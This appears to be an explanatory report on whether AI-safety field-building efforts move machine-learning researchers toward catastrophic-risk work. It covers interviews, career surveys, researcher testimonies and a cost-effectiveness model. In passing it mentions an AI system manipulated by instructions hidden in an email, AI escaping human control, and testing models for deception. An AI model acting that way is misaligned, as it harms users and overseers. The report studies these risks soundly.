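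Chance is a reasonable explanation for this apparent paradox. If all 82 respondents had been equally likely to act, there would be about a one-in-six chance that nobody in a group of 11 did. The two questions also measured different things. A vision researcher could have no wish to become an alignment researcher and still start checking their own models for unintended behaviour. But the result is a reason for any programme to be cautious about using interest stated at the end of a persuasive conversation to predict what people will do.

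The follow-up had no comparison group, so it relied on the researchers' own judgment of how the interview had affected them. Several impressive systems appeared in April and May 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and Google's language model PaLM. Someone whose views changed because of those systems might have partly credited a recent conversation about the same subject. People who had enjoyed talking to Gates may also have wanted to give an encouraging answer.

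### Which researchers were affected

Near the end of some interviews, Gates asked whether the researcher had changed their mind on anything. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said yes. Saying yes was the best predictor of reporting a lasting effect months later, with a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of those who said no, 19 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds, so 41% is too high an estimate for all the interviewees.

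Unfamiliarity with the subject also mattered somewhat. Almost all of the 12 who acted had never heard of AI alignment. This makes sense, because people who already knew the argument had had time to act on it earlier.

Agreement with the argument was a poor guide:

| View during the interview | Later reported a new action |
|---|---|
| Accepted the argument about designers' intentions | 9 of 47 (19%) |
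| Did not accept it, or gave no answer | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| Accepted the argument about shutdown | 5 of 46 (11%) |
| Did not accept it, or gave no answer | 7 of 36 (19%) |

The results for the two arguments point in opposite directions, but only 12 people acted, so neither difference means much. Gates concluded that neither sympathy with the arguments nor the date by which someone expected very advanced AI predicted whether the conversation would have an effect. Researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with more highly cited work were more likely to accept the arguments, but they did not differ noticeably from the others in the follow-up.

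Members of the safety-adjacent group were more likely to find the argument plausible, but membership had no notable correlation with a lasting effect on beliefs or with taking a new action. The group had only 17 members, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the finding is some evidence against the safety-adjacent strategy, which works only if recruits act on the argument as well as accept it.

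Researchers in computational neuroscience or biology were more likely to report a new action, with a correlation of 0.37. This is probably not worth acting on, because the analysis compared several hundred pairs of traits and answers, and about one in twenty unrelated pairs will meet the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. One person also sorted most of the interview answers into categories, and nobody checked the sorting systematically.

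Gates could now learn far more by looking up what the interviewees have published since 2022. Outsiders can do this only for Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, who let Gates publish their transcripts under their names, because the other transcripts are anonymous.

### Calls with experienced researchers

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered similar conversations to professors, engineers and other experienced machine-learning professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 of them for an average of 37 minutes each, and 96% had only one call (Arkose, 2025). During the calls, Arkose introduced catastrophic risk, related it to the person's own research and suggested jobs, funding or contacts.

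Arkose reached many people from outside AI safety. It found 179 of the 311 by emailing researchers who had published at leading conferences, and its emails had an overall response rate of 2.3%. In a 2025 funding appeal, Arkose judged that 46% of the people it had reached by email had known nothing about AI safety before the call, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. That suggests it reached roughly 80 people with no earlier knowledge, which is more than most safety courses reach.

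Arkose most often quoted the figure that 78% of professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. This covers only the 52% who filled in a form straight after their first call, so the share of all 311 professionals could be from 41% to 89%. The form also asked for a prediction, so someone who planned to read two papers that weekend could sincerely say that the call had sped them up, whether or not they went on to read them.

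Most of the predicted changes were small. Arkose reported that, of the first 86 people to give feedback, 53 expected an acceleration of up to three months, 12 expected one of three to twelve months, and three reported a "significant trajectory change". People who expected an acceleration may already have been heading in the same direction. A trajectory change is closer to what a field-builder hoping to convert sceptics would want, but there were still only three after 115 forms.

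Arkose also sent a form six months after each call, and had received 12 replies by the time it had held 223 calls. Five respondents had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are the right outcomes to ask about, and much clearer than Gates's "new actions". But people who had done something had more reason to reply, and those who applied for jobs may not have got them. Arkose later said that concern for participants' privacy made it hard to publish specific successes.

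Arkose cost around $1,000 per call to run. If nobody who skipped the form changed direction, each of the three reported changes in direction cost about $74,000, much less than a doctoral fellowship. That would be good value if all three people now lead research on catastrophic risk, but Arkose recorded their answers immediately after the call, so the answers don't show what they did later.

Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Funders gave it little or no feedback, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked. Arkose had listed the possibility that its model was "just too hard to do", since it asked people with established careers to change direction after a single conversation.

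### What researchers like to read and hear

An organiser also has to choose how to present the argument. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave about 28 randomly chosen conference authors the same eight introductions to AI safety, which took roughly three and a half hours in total. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

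The researchers preferred technical pieces, especially those by machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose grants are discussed above. A talk by Joseph Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last overall. ML Safety Scholars had assigned its students Carlsmith's report on the same subject, which makes an argument that ordinary researchers seem to dislike. In comments, they complained about philosophical reasoning, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

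The second most popular item was Gates's own talk, which spends its first 23 minutes arguing that AI poses an existential risk, so the ratings don't clearly support playing down catastrophe. Style and evidence may matter more than whether the speaker mentions extinction. The readers also saw the authors' names and read the pieces in a fixed order, so reputation or reading order could have affected the scores.

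Gates and Burns measured how much researchers approved of each piece, which doesn't show whether it persuaded them. A researcher might give Steinhardt's essays 7 out of 7 because they confirm what the researcher already thinks. One reader of the study suggested asking how far each piece had shifted people's views on existential risk, and worried that gentler introductions might win people over to work that matters less for reducing that risk.

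Marius Hobbhahn reached similar conclusions about how to discuss AI risk from roughly 100 to 200 conversations with academics, mostly doctoral students, during his master's and doctoral studies. These included short chats, poster sessions and talks. He found that people were usually curious, that they were more interested in technical discussion than in alarm, and that explaining the problem worked better than trying to convert anyone. He generally found it easier not to mention extinction unless someone asked.

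That last habit leaves the second step of safety-adjacent recruitment unfinished, because a listener may go home intending to work on interpretability without having heard the catastrophic-risk argument. Hobbhahn also noticed that some people wanted credit for safety work and began explaining how their existing research was somehow related, which is the relabelling problem again. He admitted to doing this himself.

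In Hobbhahn's experience, bachelor's and master's students were the most receptive, while postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of them. Gates (2022) similarly warned in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that people with established careers have firmer views of the world and need more of a dialogue before they change their minds. Hobbhahn knows of people who entered AI safety because of conversations with him. His advice on how to hold these conversations is useful, but he gave no number and did not follow up systematically, so his account is weak evidence of how often they change careers.

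### Knowing, agreeing and acting

Two recent studies do not show that exposure to the argument changes what researchers do, though they are easy to misread that way. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that those who knew more about safety concepts tended to be more concerned. For example, 41% of the people less familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well.

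The relationships were weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It had almost no correlation (0.09) with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77% of the whole sample held.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. It is just as plausible that people who are already worried read more about the subject because they have more reason to. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary and are worried, so they could account for a good part of the correlation between familiarity and worry even if reading changed no one's mind. The same doubt applies to *Analysis of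 AI safety surveys for field building insights*, which found more sympathy for alignment research among researchers who had thought extensively about very advanced AI.

Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem, and it is the only evidence here that comes from randomly assigning people to read different arguments. Each participant read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

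A much longer event did change opinions, at least that evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event of about an hour. It included a lecture based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Eighty-nine of roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

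The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that was a move of just one of the survey's broad answer bands. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits Gates's finding that people new to alignment were more likely to act.

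The audience had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, so they were very different from a random group of machine-learning researchers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker who had just spent an hour making his case.

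Each of the studies above measured something different, and only Gates's follow-up and Arkose's six-month form asked about work after the event:

| Evidence | People | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews | 82 conference authors | Self-reported lasting effect on beliefs; new action at work | After 5–6 months |
| Arkose's first form | About 160 professionals | Expected change in involvement | Straight after the call |
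| Arkose's six-month form | 12 professionals | Job applications and new research | After 6 months |
| Gates and Burns | About 28 conference authors | Liking, agreement and informativeness | After reading |
| Hobbhahn's conversations | 100–200 academics | His own impressions | During the conversations |
| Field | 111 AI experts | Link between familiarity and concern; change of opinion after one text | In one sitting |
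| Kestin and Soares | 89 lecture attendees | Change in estimated risk | The same evening |

A correlation between knowledge and concern would exist even if every worried researcher had become worried first and read the literature afterwards. In that case, teaching the literature to sceptics might achieve nothing. Surveying the same people before and after a lecture deals with this problem better, because only an hour separates their answers. But the new opinion may fade, and a robustness researcher can become more worried and still go on working on the same image classifiers.

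Researchers make a lasting change to their work only if they stay convinced and have the time, money and freedom to act. Of the 47 people in Gates's follow-up who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 38 reported no new action at work. Three people who had not accepted it did report one. Career surveys about what brought people into the field leave out researchers who accepted the argument but did not change their work.

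## Why do some researchers move to catastrophic risk while others stay?

Unlike Gates's follow-up, career surveys start with people who already work on catastrophic risk, or seem likely to, and look back at what led them there. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran two such surveys, in 2020 and 2023.

### What people in the field remember

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their current careers. Respondents had no list to choose from, and some named a partner or their own curiosity. Many worked at AI companies or at organisations doing technical research, policy or field-building, and others were promising people early in their careers.

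| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | 66 | 20% |
| Effective-altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course | 5 | 2% |

Nearly all the commonly named influences are open about their concerns. The university groups mostly focused on effective altruism or AI safety, and Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of the influences is a robustness grant or an ML-safety course.

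These counts depend on how many people each influence reached as well as on how often it worked, so a low count for safety-adjacent recruitment doesn't show that it rarely works. If student groups reached 10,000 people and moved 80 of them into the field, while a grant programme paid 50 robustness researchers and moved three, the groups would get 80 mentions and the grants three. But the grants would have succeeded more than seven times as often (6% against 0.8%).

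Open Philanthropy's 2021 robustness grants went to nine researchers. If four of them had moved to catastrophic risk, answered the survey and named the grant, the success rate would have been 44%, but the grants could still have been missing from the published list, where every item had at least five mentions. The survey also came too early for ML Safety Scholars, whose 63 graduates were mostly still undergraduates in 2023.

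The choice of respondents biases the results further. Coefficient Giving wanted to evaluate its own grants, and it found some respondents through field-building organisations. It also suspected that its name on the survey made people think of programmes it had funded. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that its team was funding. Coefficient Giving tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

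The 2020 survey, which covered "longtermist" work, had the same problem in a stronger form. Such work aims to improve the long-run future, partly by preventing catastrophes. Respondents were all invited, and no question received more than 217 answers. The funder was looking for promising people influenced by effective altruism or related ideas, so the survey was bound to find that those ideas were influential. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported that 39% of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one, but gave no separate count of established machine-learning researchers, who were probably few. On average, respondents first came across the ideas at age 20.

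Rose warned that the data mainly cover success stories. They include very little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions. A robustness researcher who took a safety grant and kept working on robustness would not normally have been invited.

A survey result from 2020 suggests another reason grants might get too little credit. By one measure, direct contact with particular people, including conversations, accounted for about 30% of the credit for respondents' largest influences, compared with 40% for organisations and 15% for books, blogs and other writing. A student on a robustness grant might change direction after months of talking with a colleague who worries about catastrophic risk. If asked later what influenced them, the student would probably name the colleague, even if the grant was the reason the two were in the same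 lab.

People can also become interested in AI safety first and study machine learning because of it, the reverse of the order that safety-adjacent recruitment assumes. Marius Hobbhahn, whose conversations with academics appear above, told Coefficient Giving that someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In a career database, he could be mistaken for a machine-learning student who later moved to AI safety.

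### Bengio, Carlini and Kolter

Three established researchers have publicly described how their views changed. They are far too few, and too famous, to show how often such changes happen, but the surveys mostly miss researchers with careers like theirs.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and deep learning pioneer, read a draft of *Human Compatible* around 2019. In the book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he followed the argument intellectually but still believed AI research was heading in a good direction. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to build deliberate reasoning into neural networks.

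Bengio already cared about AI's effects on society. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and he led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. If work on related problems naturally led people to prioritize catastrophic risk, he should have done so early. By his own account, neither that work nor the book was enough to make him do so.

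He changed his mind because of ChatGPT. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the abilities still missing. He shortened his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He told TIME that the change was psychologically very challenging, and it took him all winter and much of the spring to begin adjusting.

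Bengio says he started reading more about AI safety after this, when he was already worried. A syllabus relies on the opposite order, with reading leading to worry. His account supports the doubt that knowledge caused concern in Field's survey, where people who knew more about safety were also more concerned. His concern also doesn't depend on thinking catastrophe is likely. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

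Nicholas Carlini also heard the case for caution in 2019, when he argued against it at an OpenAI dinner about GPT-2. He now thinks he was right that GPT-2 was harmless but "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone and the people who worried about its successors had a point.

Carlini's explanation for the change is close to Bengio's. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he looked back at the talks he gave between about 2018 and 2021 and concluded, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He had treated language models as toys with no practical use, even after GPT-3 and PaLM. Around 2021 he dismissed their applications because he believed that training a model to predict the next word could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. Later models far exceeded that limit and became extremely useful in his own work.

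Carlini's argument for persuading his 2019 self starts with the claim that language models will become much more capable. He told readers who reject this claim that nothing else he wrote would convince them. If he is right about people like himself, an organiser should first address capabilities with a robustness researcher, before explaining misalignment, because the researcher's real objection may be that the systems will never be good enough to be dangerous.

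Zico Kolter, who received one of the robustness grants and now chairs OpenAI's safety committee, has changed his mind less completely. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), he divided the dangers into three stages. In the first, outsiders manipulate someone's AI system, for instance by hiding instructions in an email it reads. In the second, users use very capable systems for harmful ends such as bioweapons. In the third, the AI escapes human control.

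Kolter said loss of control had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him but was becoming "much more tangible". Research he had considered speculative a few years earlier no longer seemed so, and he wondered whether he was "late to the game". Yet he does little academic research on loss of control and works mostly on manipulation and misuse. His talk *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* covered defences against jailbreaks, safer early training and ways to prevent unwanted copying of a model's abilities. Some of this is catastrophic-risk work, because the misuses he lists include bioweapons, but it also suits the skills of a robustness researcher.

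He doesn't name a single event that changed his view, but he told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that very few people, even those deep inside machine learning, had foreseen "the explosion of capabilities". He knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend the company's launch party in 2015, so he had probably been hearing these arguments for a decade.

His position at OpenAI could also have affected him. He joined the board in 2024, and the conversation about loss of control took place in February 2025. Someone whose committee can delay the release of a new model has a practical reason to take such scenarios seriously. But the appointment drew on expertise he already had. Carnegie Mellon University quoted him as looking forward to sharing his knowledge of "AI safety and robustness".

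Carlini seems to have taken the job after his views changed. Besides his difficulties with publishing at Google DeepMind, he gave three reasons for choosing Anthropic over a university or a new non-profit. He could influence the most advanced models before their release, he was better at technical work than at advising, and he could easily leave Anthropic. He did not expect fully general AI within two or three years, and said he would probably have to rethink his plans if that began to look possible.

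None of the three credits a grant, a course or a persuasive conversation. All of them knew of the argument well before it affected them, and all point to progress in AI systems, Bengio and Carlini explicitly. They may give this explanation partly because it can seem more respectable for a scientist to say that evidence changed their mind than that a friend or an employer did. Carlini, at least, could check his account against recordings of his old views.

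Their accounts are still compatible with the argument having had some effect. Thousands of researchers saw ChatGPT released and continued their existing work. Bengio may have recognised what rapid progress could mean sooner because he had read Russell's book. Outreach could then work with a delay, by giving researchers an idea that seems far-fetched until the technology advances.

Comparing Gates's interviewees with similar conference authors whom Gates never emailed could show whether early exposure matters, because even the follow-up came four months before ChatGPT. If it does, the interviewees should have moved towards catastrophic risk after November 2022 more often than the other authors.

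### Reasons for staying

Carlini also comes closest, among the robustness researchers discussed here, to publicly rejecting the priority on catastrophic risk. He works on dangerous misuse, but he does not think catastrophic risk should come first for everyone. In his talk to language-model researchers, he asked which harms they should focus on and answered "all of them". He said he wanted to move people away from making models more capable, not from present harms to long-term ones.

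His view of what to prioritize depends on how much he expects language models to improve. He would advise people not to work on the more speculative dangers if he knew that models would stop improving much within a year or two, but he would favour that work if he knew that they would soon do every task a person can do. He considers both futures plausible. A robustness researcher who expects a plateau can therefore reasonably stay in robustness while accepting every step of the catastrophic-risk argument except the one about future abilities.

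Bengio used to have a reason of this kind. When human-level AI seemed very distant, he assumed it would be built with methods quite unlike current ones, so he found it hard to see how anyone could design safety measures for it in advance. That objection is much weaker now that researchers can experiment on very capable models.

Some researchers accept the argument for prioritizing catastrophic risk but stay in their field because their skills suit it. Carlini says researchers are not interchangeable and that he couldn't be expected to do equally good work on an arbitrary problem, so he leaves misalignment to people who know how to study it. Kolter's research shows a similar pattern, and Gates's interviewees tended to want projects close to their own. This suggests that robustness researchers who move will mostly go to jailbreaks, misuse and security, where their methods still work, rather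 than to loss of control, which worries many funders most.

Some researchers stay because they like their subject. After Carlini gave a talk at a cryptography conference in 2025, a cryptographer asked why he was trying to recruit people who had not caused the problem, and added, "I just want to work on my nicely scoped math proofs." Carlini admitted he had no great answer. The cryptographer had not disputed the danger, so a better argument about it would probably have made no difference.

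The phrase "nicely scoped" also suggests a professional incentive. A paper on adversarial robustness can report how often a model withstands attacks of a given size, and reviewers can compare that number with earlier results, but work on loss of control has no comparable measure. Kolter says researchers still judge how much a piece of work reduces the chance of catastrophe on "vibes", and he wants better ways to quantify it. An assistant professor with a few years to earn tenure would presumably find the measurable problem safer, though there is little evidence on tenure itself.

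Publication rules can lead researchers either to move to catastrophic risk or to stay where they are. Much of the work on dangerous abilities takes place inside companies, which may restrict what their staff publish. Carlini left Google DeepMind mainly over such restrictions. Before joining Anthropic, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, partly about its approach to publishing. He acknowledged that the assurances he got may have been special treatment. A less well-known researcher might have to choose between working close to the most advanced models and publishing the papers they would need to return to a university.

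Grant terms often let researchers keep working on their original topic, so the grants give them no financial reason to change. Open Philanthropy renewed robustness grants to people who were still working on robustness. Schmidt Sciences has listed Kolter under two programmes, "AI Safety Science" and "Science of Trustworthy AI", with the same description of his work on both pages.

Other grants make it easier to leave. Hobbhahn said that personal grants were very important to him because he had worried about whether safety work was financially responsible and offered a stable career. Once he had the money, he felt there was "no excuse anymore". He paused his doctorate, joined MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He had believed for years that the risk was serious, so the grants did not change his mind about that. Such grants may be just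 as useful to a robustness researcher who is already convinced but needs an income.

Bengio adds a more personal obstacle, which is that most researchers want to see their work as good for the world and find it painful to consider that it may be contributing to something very destructive. He thinks this leads people to dismiss the idea or take comfort in reassuring arguments. The explanation fits people who build more powerful systems better than people who study how models fail, because a robustness researcher can accept the danger and still feel proud of their work. It is also easy to abuse, because anyone can use it to accuse a sceptic of denial. Bengio asks both camps, and himself, to watch for this kind of bias.

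These obstacles call for different responses:

| Reason for staying | Example | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI progress to stall | Carlini's plateau scenario | More capable systems |
| Skills fit another problem | Carlini on misalignment | Projects that use the same methods |
| Prefers the current subject | The cryptographer | Possibly nothing |
| Results are hard to measure | Kolter on loss of control | Accepted tests and benchmarks |
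| Worries about income or career | Hobbhahn before his grants | Personal funding |

A course that explains the risk well addresses none of these directly, except perhaps the first. This may be part of why so many of Gates's interviewees accepted the argument about designers' intentions but reported no new action at work.

### Did researchers in general become more worried?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached everyone in machine learning at about the same time, whether or not they were on safety grants or had taken safety courses. If a researcher joined a programme in 2021 and was working on catastrophic risk by 2024, the programme may have caused the move, but the release of these models is a very strong alternative explanation.

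It is hard to show that concern rose across the whole profession. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as when the organisers asked in 2022, before ChatGPT. Field found in 2025 that 77% of experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that was a different question, asked only once, so it can't establish a trend. The 2026 figures from the Harvard lecture are even weaker evidence, because hardly any of the audience were researchers.

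A flat median doesn't rule out that researchers now see the problem as more urgent. Someone who thought in 2021 that AI had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, probably late in the century, might now give the same 5% but expect the danger within ten years. Their survey answer would be the same, but they would have a much stronger reason to change jobs. Bengio's account is largely about timing. He had accepted for years that superhuman AI might be dangerous, and then decided that it might be close.

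Research topics may change more slowly than opinions. Carlini estimated that safety papers made up about the same share of the language-model conference in 2025 as in 2024. His counts were quick and cover only two years, both well after ChatGPT's release, so they would miss any jump in 2023. But they show no steady movement of language-model researchers into safety. Visible cases, such as Carlini himself, could make the movement look larger than it is.

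Coefficient Giving's field-building staff think that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often meet the subject directly. A student working on robustness in 2018 might never have heard the argument about catastrophic risk without a course or a worried colleague, while a student today has probably heard it several times before taking a course. If so, more of the people who move to catastrophic-risk work would have done so anyway, and a programme that looks as successful as its 2018 predecessor may be causing fewer of its participants' moves.

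The dates when individual fellows changed topic could help separate the two explanations. If the Open Phil AI Fellowship caused the changes, they should come at a similar stage of the fellowship in every class, perhaps in the second or third year. That would be about 2020 or 2021 for the 2018 class, and about 2023 or 2024 for the 2021 class. If progress in AI caused them, both classes should have moved mostly in 2023. Because the two explanations imply nearly the same dates for the 2021 class, the test has to rely on the early classes, whose moves can be dated from their papers.

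## How large a shift have organisers assumed, and how could it be measured?

Organisers deciding whether to run another competition can't wait five years to see what the last entrants went on to study, so they have to guess how many will shift their research. The Center for AI Safety published its guesses in July 2023 in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, which models three programmes at the NeurIPS conference. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition, the ML Safety Social was a gathering for attendees, and the ML Safety Workshop invited researchers to submit papers. All three had a technical subject, although the workshop also gave awards to researchers who added an existential-risk analysis to their paper's appendix.

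### How the Center counts research

The Center measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, and done now. The Center converts all other research into this unit by multiplying seven factors and adding up the result over a 60-year career:

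QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × S × A × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

| Factor | Meaning | Values the Center used |
|---|---|---|
| L | Research labour | 1 for a full-time year |
| S | Type of researcher | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, doctoral student 0.1 |
| A | Ability, compared with the average machine-learning researcher | 1 for everyone in these three programmes |
| R | Relevance of the topic, compared with robustness | Robustness 1, trojans 10, power aversion 100 |
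| P | Productivity, compared with the person's peak | Lower early in a career |
| D | Time discount | Each year of delay removes 20% of the value |
| K | Probability of still working in AI | Falls over time |

Power aversion means keeping AI systems from seeking power. A relevance of 100 for a topic means the Center would trade 100 hours of robustness research for one hour of research on that topic, if the researchers were otherwise alike. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants produce, minus the number they would have produced without it.

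The Center's simplest example is a $100,000 programme for 100 researchers working on topics irrelevant to safety. Each has a 1% chance of moving to robustness for the rest of a 60-year career. With every other factor set to 1, this gives 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per person, or 60 in total.

The time discount makes a large difference to such figures. Research done ten years from now counts for about a tenth as much as research done today, and 60 years of steady work count as about 4.5 years. The Center discounts later research because young fields often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence. It acknowledged that others think the most useful safety work will need more advanced models, which would be a reason to value later research more.

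The Center's guesses are about changes of research topic, and only some of those topics are closely related to catastrophic risk. None of the seven factors is about belief, so a researcher who moves from image compression to trojans adds QARYs even if they think AI will never threaten anyone's life, and one who becomes very worried but keeps the same topic adds none.

### The 2% assumption

The Center believed that, before the trojan competition, the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were spending half their research on trojans and half on topics a tenth as relevant as robustness. The average relevance of their work was therefore

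0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

It then assumed that 2% of their research would move to trojans afterwards and stay there for many years. It assumed no lasting change for engineers. The new average is

0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15.

This calculation takes the 2% from all of the entrants' research, half of which was already on trojans, so the share on trojans rises by only one percentage point, from 50% to 51%. The Center noted that this could mean everyone changing their work very slightly, or a very small number of people changing completely. With about 200 entrants, the second case would mean two people at most, and probably fewer because many entrants were engineers.

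A reader who ran the Center's code found that the entrants counted as about 65 research scientists. After the discount and the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, a career amounts to about 4.3 years. Multiplying 65 scientists by 4.3 years and by the assumed rise of 0.1 gives about 28 QARYs, close to the published figure of 26.

If s is the share of research that moves, average relevance rises by s × (10 − 5.05), so the lasting benefit is proportional to s. This table scales the published result and ignores the short period in which people worked on their entries:

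| Share assumed to move to trojans | Rise in average relevance | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01 | 2.6 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 13 | 200 |
| 2% (the Center's figure) | 0.10 | 26 | 390 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 65 | 1,000 |

For comparison, the Center estimated that paying a very able scientist to work on trojans for a year would produce 170 QARYs per $1 million. The competition exceeds that figure only if s is above about 0.9%. With around 200 entrants, the difference between 0.9% and 2% is roughly one person changing topic.

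### The published results

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Imagined prize for power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

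The social does so well mainly because it cost about $15 per person, compared with roughly $300 for the competition and $200 for the workshop. It also attracted many professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists. A larger budget would not attract proportionally more people, so the Center did not conclude that it should run only socials.

The row for the imagined prize is the most useful for judging who shifts. The prize resembles the trojan competition, but with $15,000 less prize money and a topic, power aversion, that the Center considers ten times as relevant. The Center again assumed that 2% would shift, and it estimated a benefit about 19 times as large. But power aversion is much less related than trojans to most machine-learning researchers' work, and it is much closer to the catastrophic-risk argument that some of them reject. The share who take it up could easily be lower than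 for trojans, and the Center gave no evidence that it would be the same.

### Where the figures came from

The Center asked practitioners with direct experience of the programmes what participants worked on and how the programmes might have changed that, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another. In a footnote, it called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It recommended that future assessments examine participants' research records before and after a programme and compare them with those of a control population.

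The Center gave more detailed guesses for the workshop, to which about 107 teams had submitted papers. Practitioners expected the workshop to lead to 0.05 papers with a relevance of 100 and 0.25 papers with a relevance of 10 that nobody would otherwise have written. They also expected six papers of lower relevance, each with a 30% chance of resulting from the workshop. Counted at full value, these add up to about 9.5 units of relevance, or 0.09 per team. More than half of that total comes from the one-in-twenty chance of a single paper with a relevance of 100.

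The Center assumed that the social would raise the average relevance of attendees' research by 25%, from 0.206 to about 0.257. A reader found this surprising for a social event and traced it to one line of code, which adds 20.6 units of relevance and spreads them over 400 attendees. The reader took the line to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2. It could also mean that the Center expected one attendee to have a one-in-five chance of moving to a topic with a relevance of 100, which would supply 20 of the 20.6 units. If so, nearly all of the social's 150 QARYs come from the chance that one person makes that change.

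Field-builders should probably take small chances of large benefits into account. But they cannot learn from experience whether such a chance is one in five or one in fifty, because they would have to run dozens of socials and follow the attendees for years.

Another commenter asked how the Center had estimated the number of "conversions". The Center gave the breakdown for the workshop. It said that in future it would want to survey participants before and after rather than rely on practitioners' intuitions, and that better methods might give quite different numbers. The commenter still had no strong sense of where the numbers came from or why the practitioners believed them. The commenter wrote that the approach was fine for turning intuitions into decisions, but not obviously very useful to anyone else.

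The Center also argued that its ranking of the programmes didn't depend much on conversions. The assumed changes in relevance differed between programmes by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. The commenter replied that the ranking would change if workshops produced 100 times as many conversions as socials, or the reverse.

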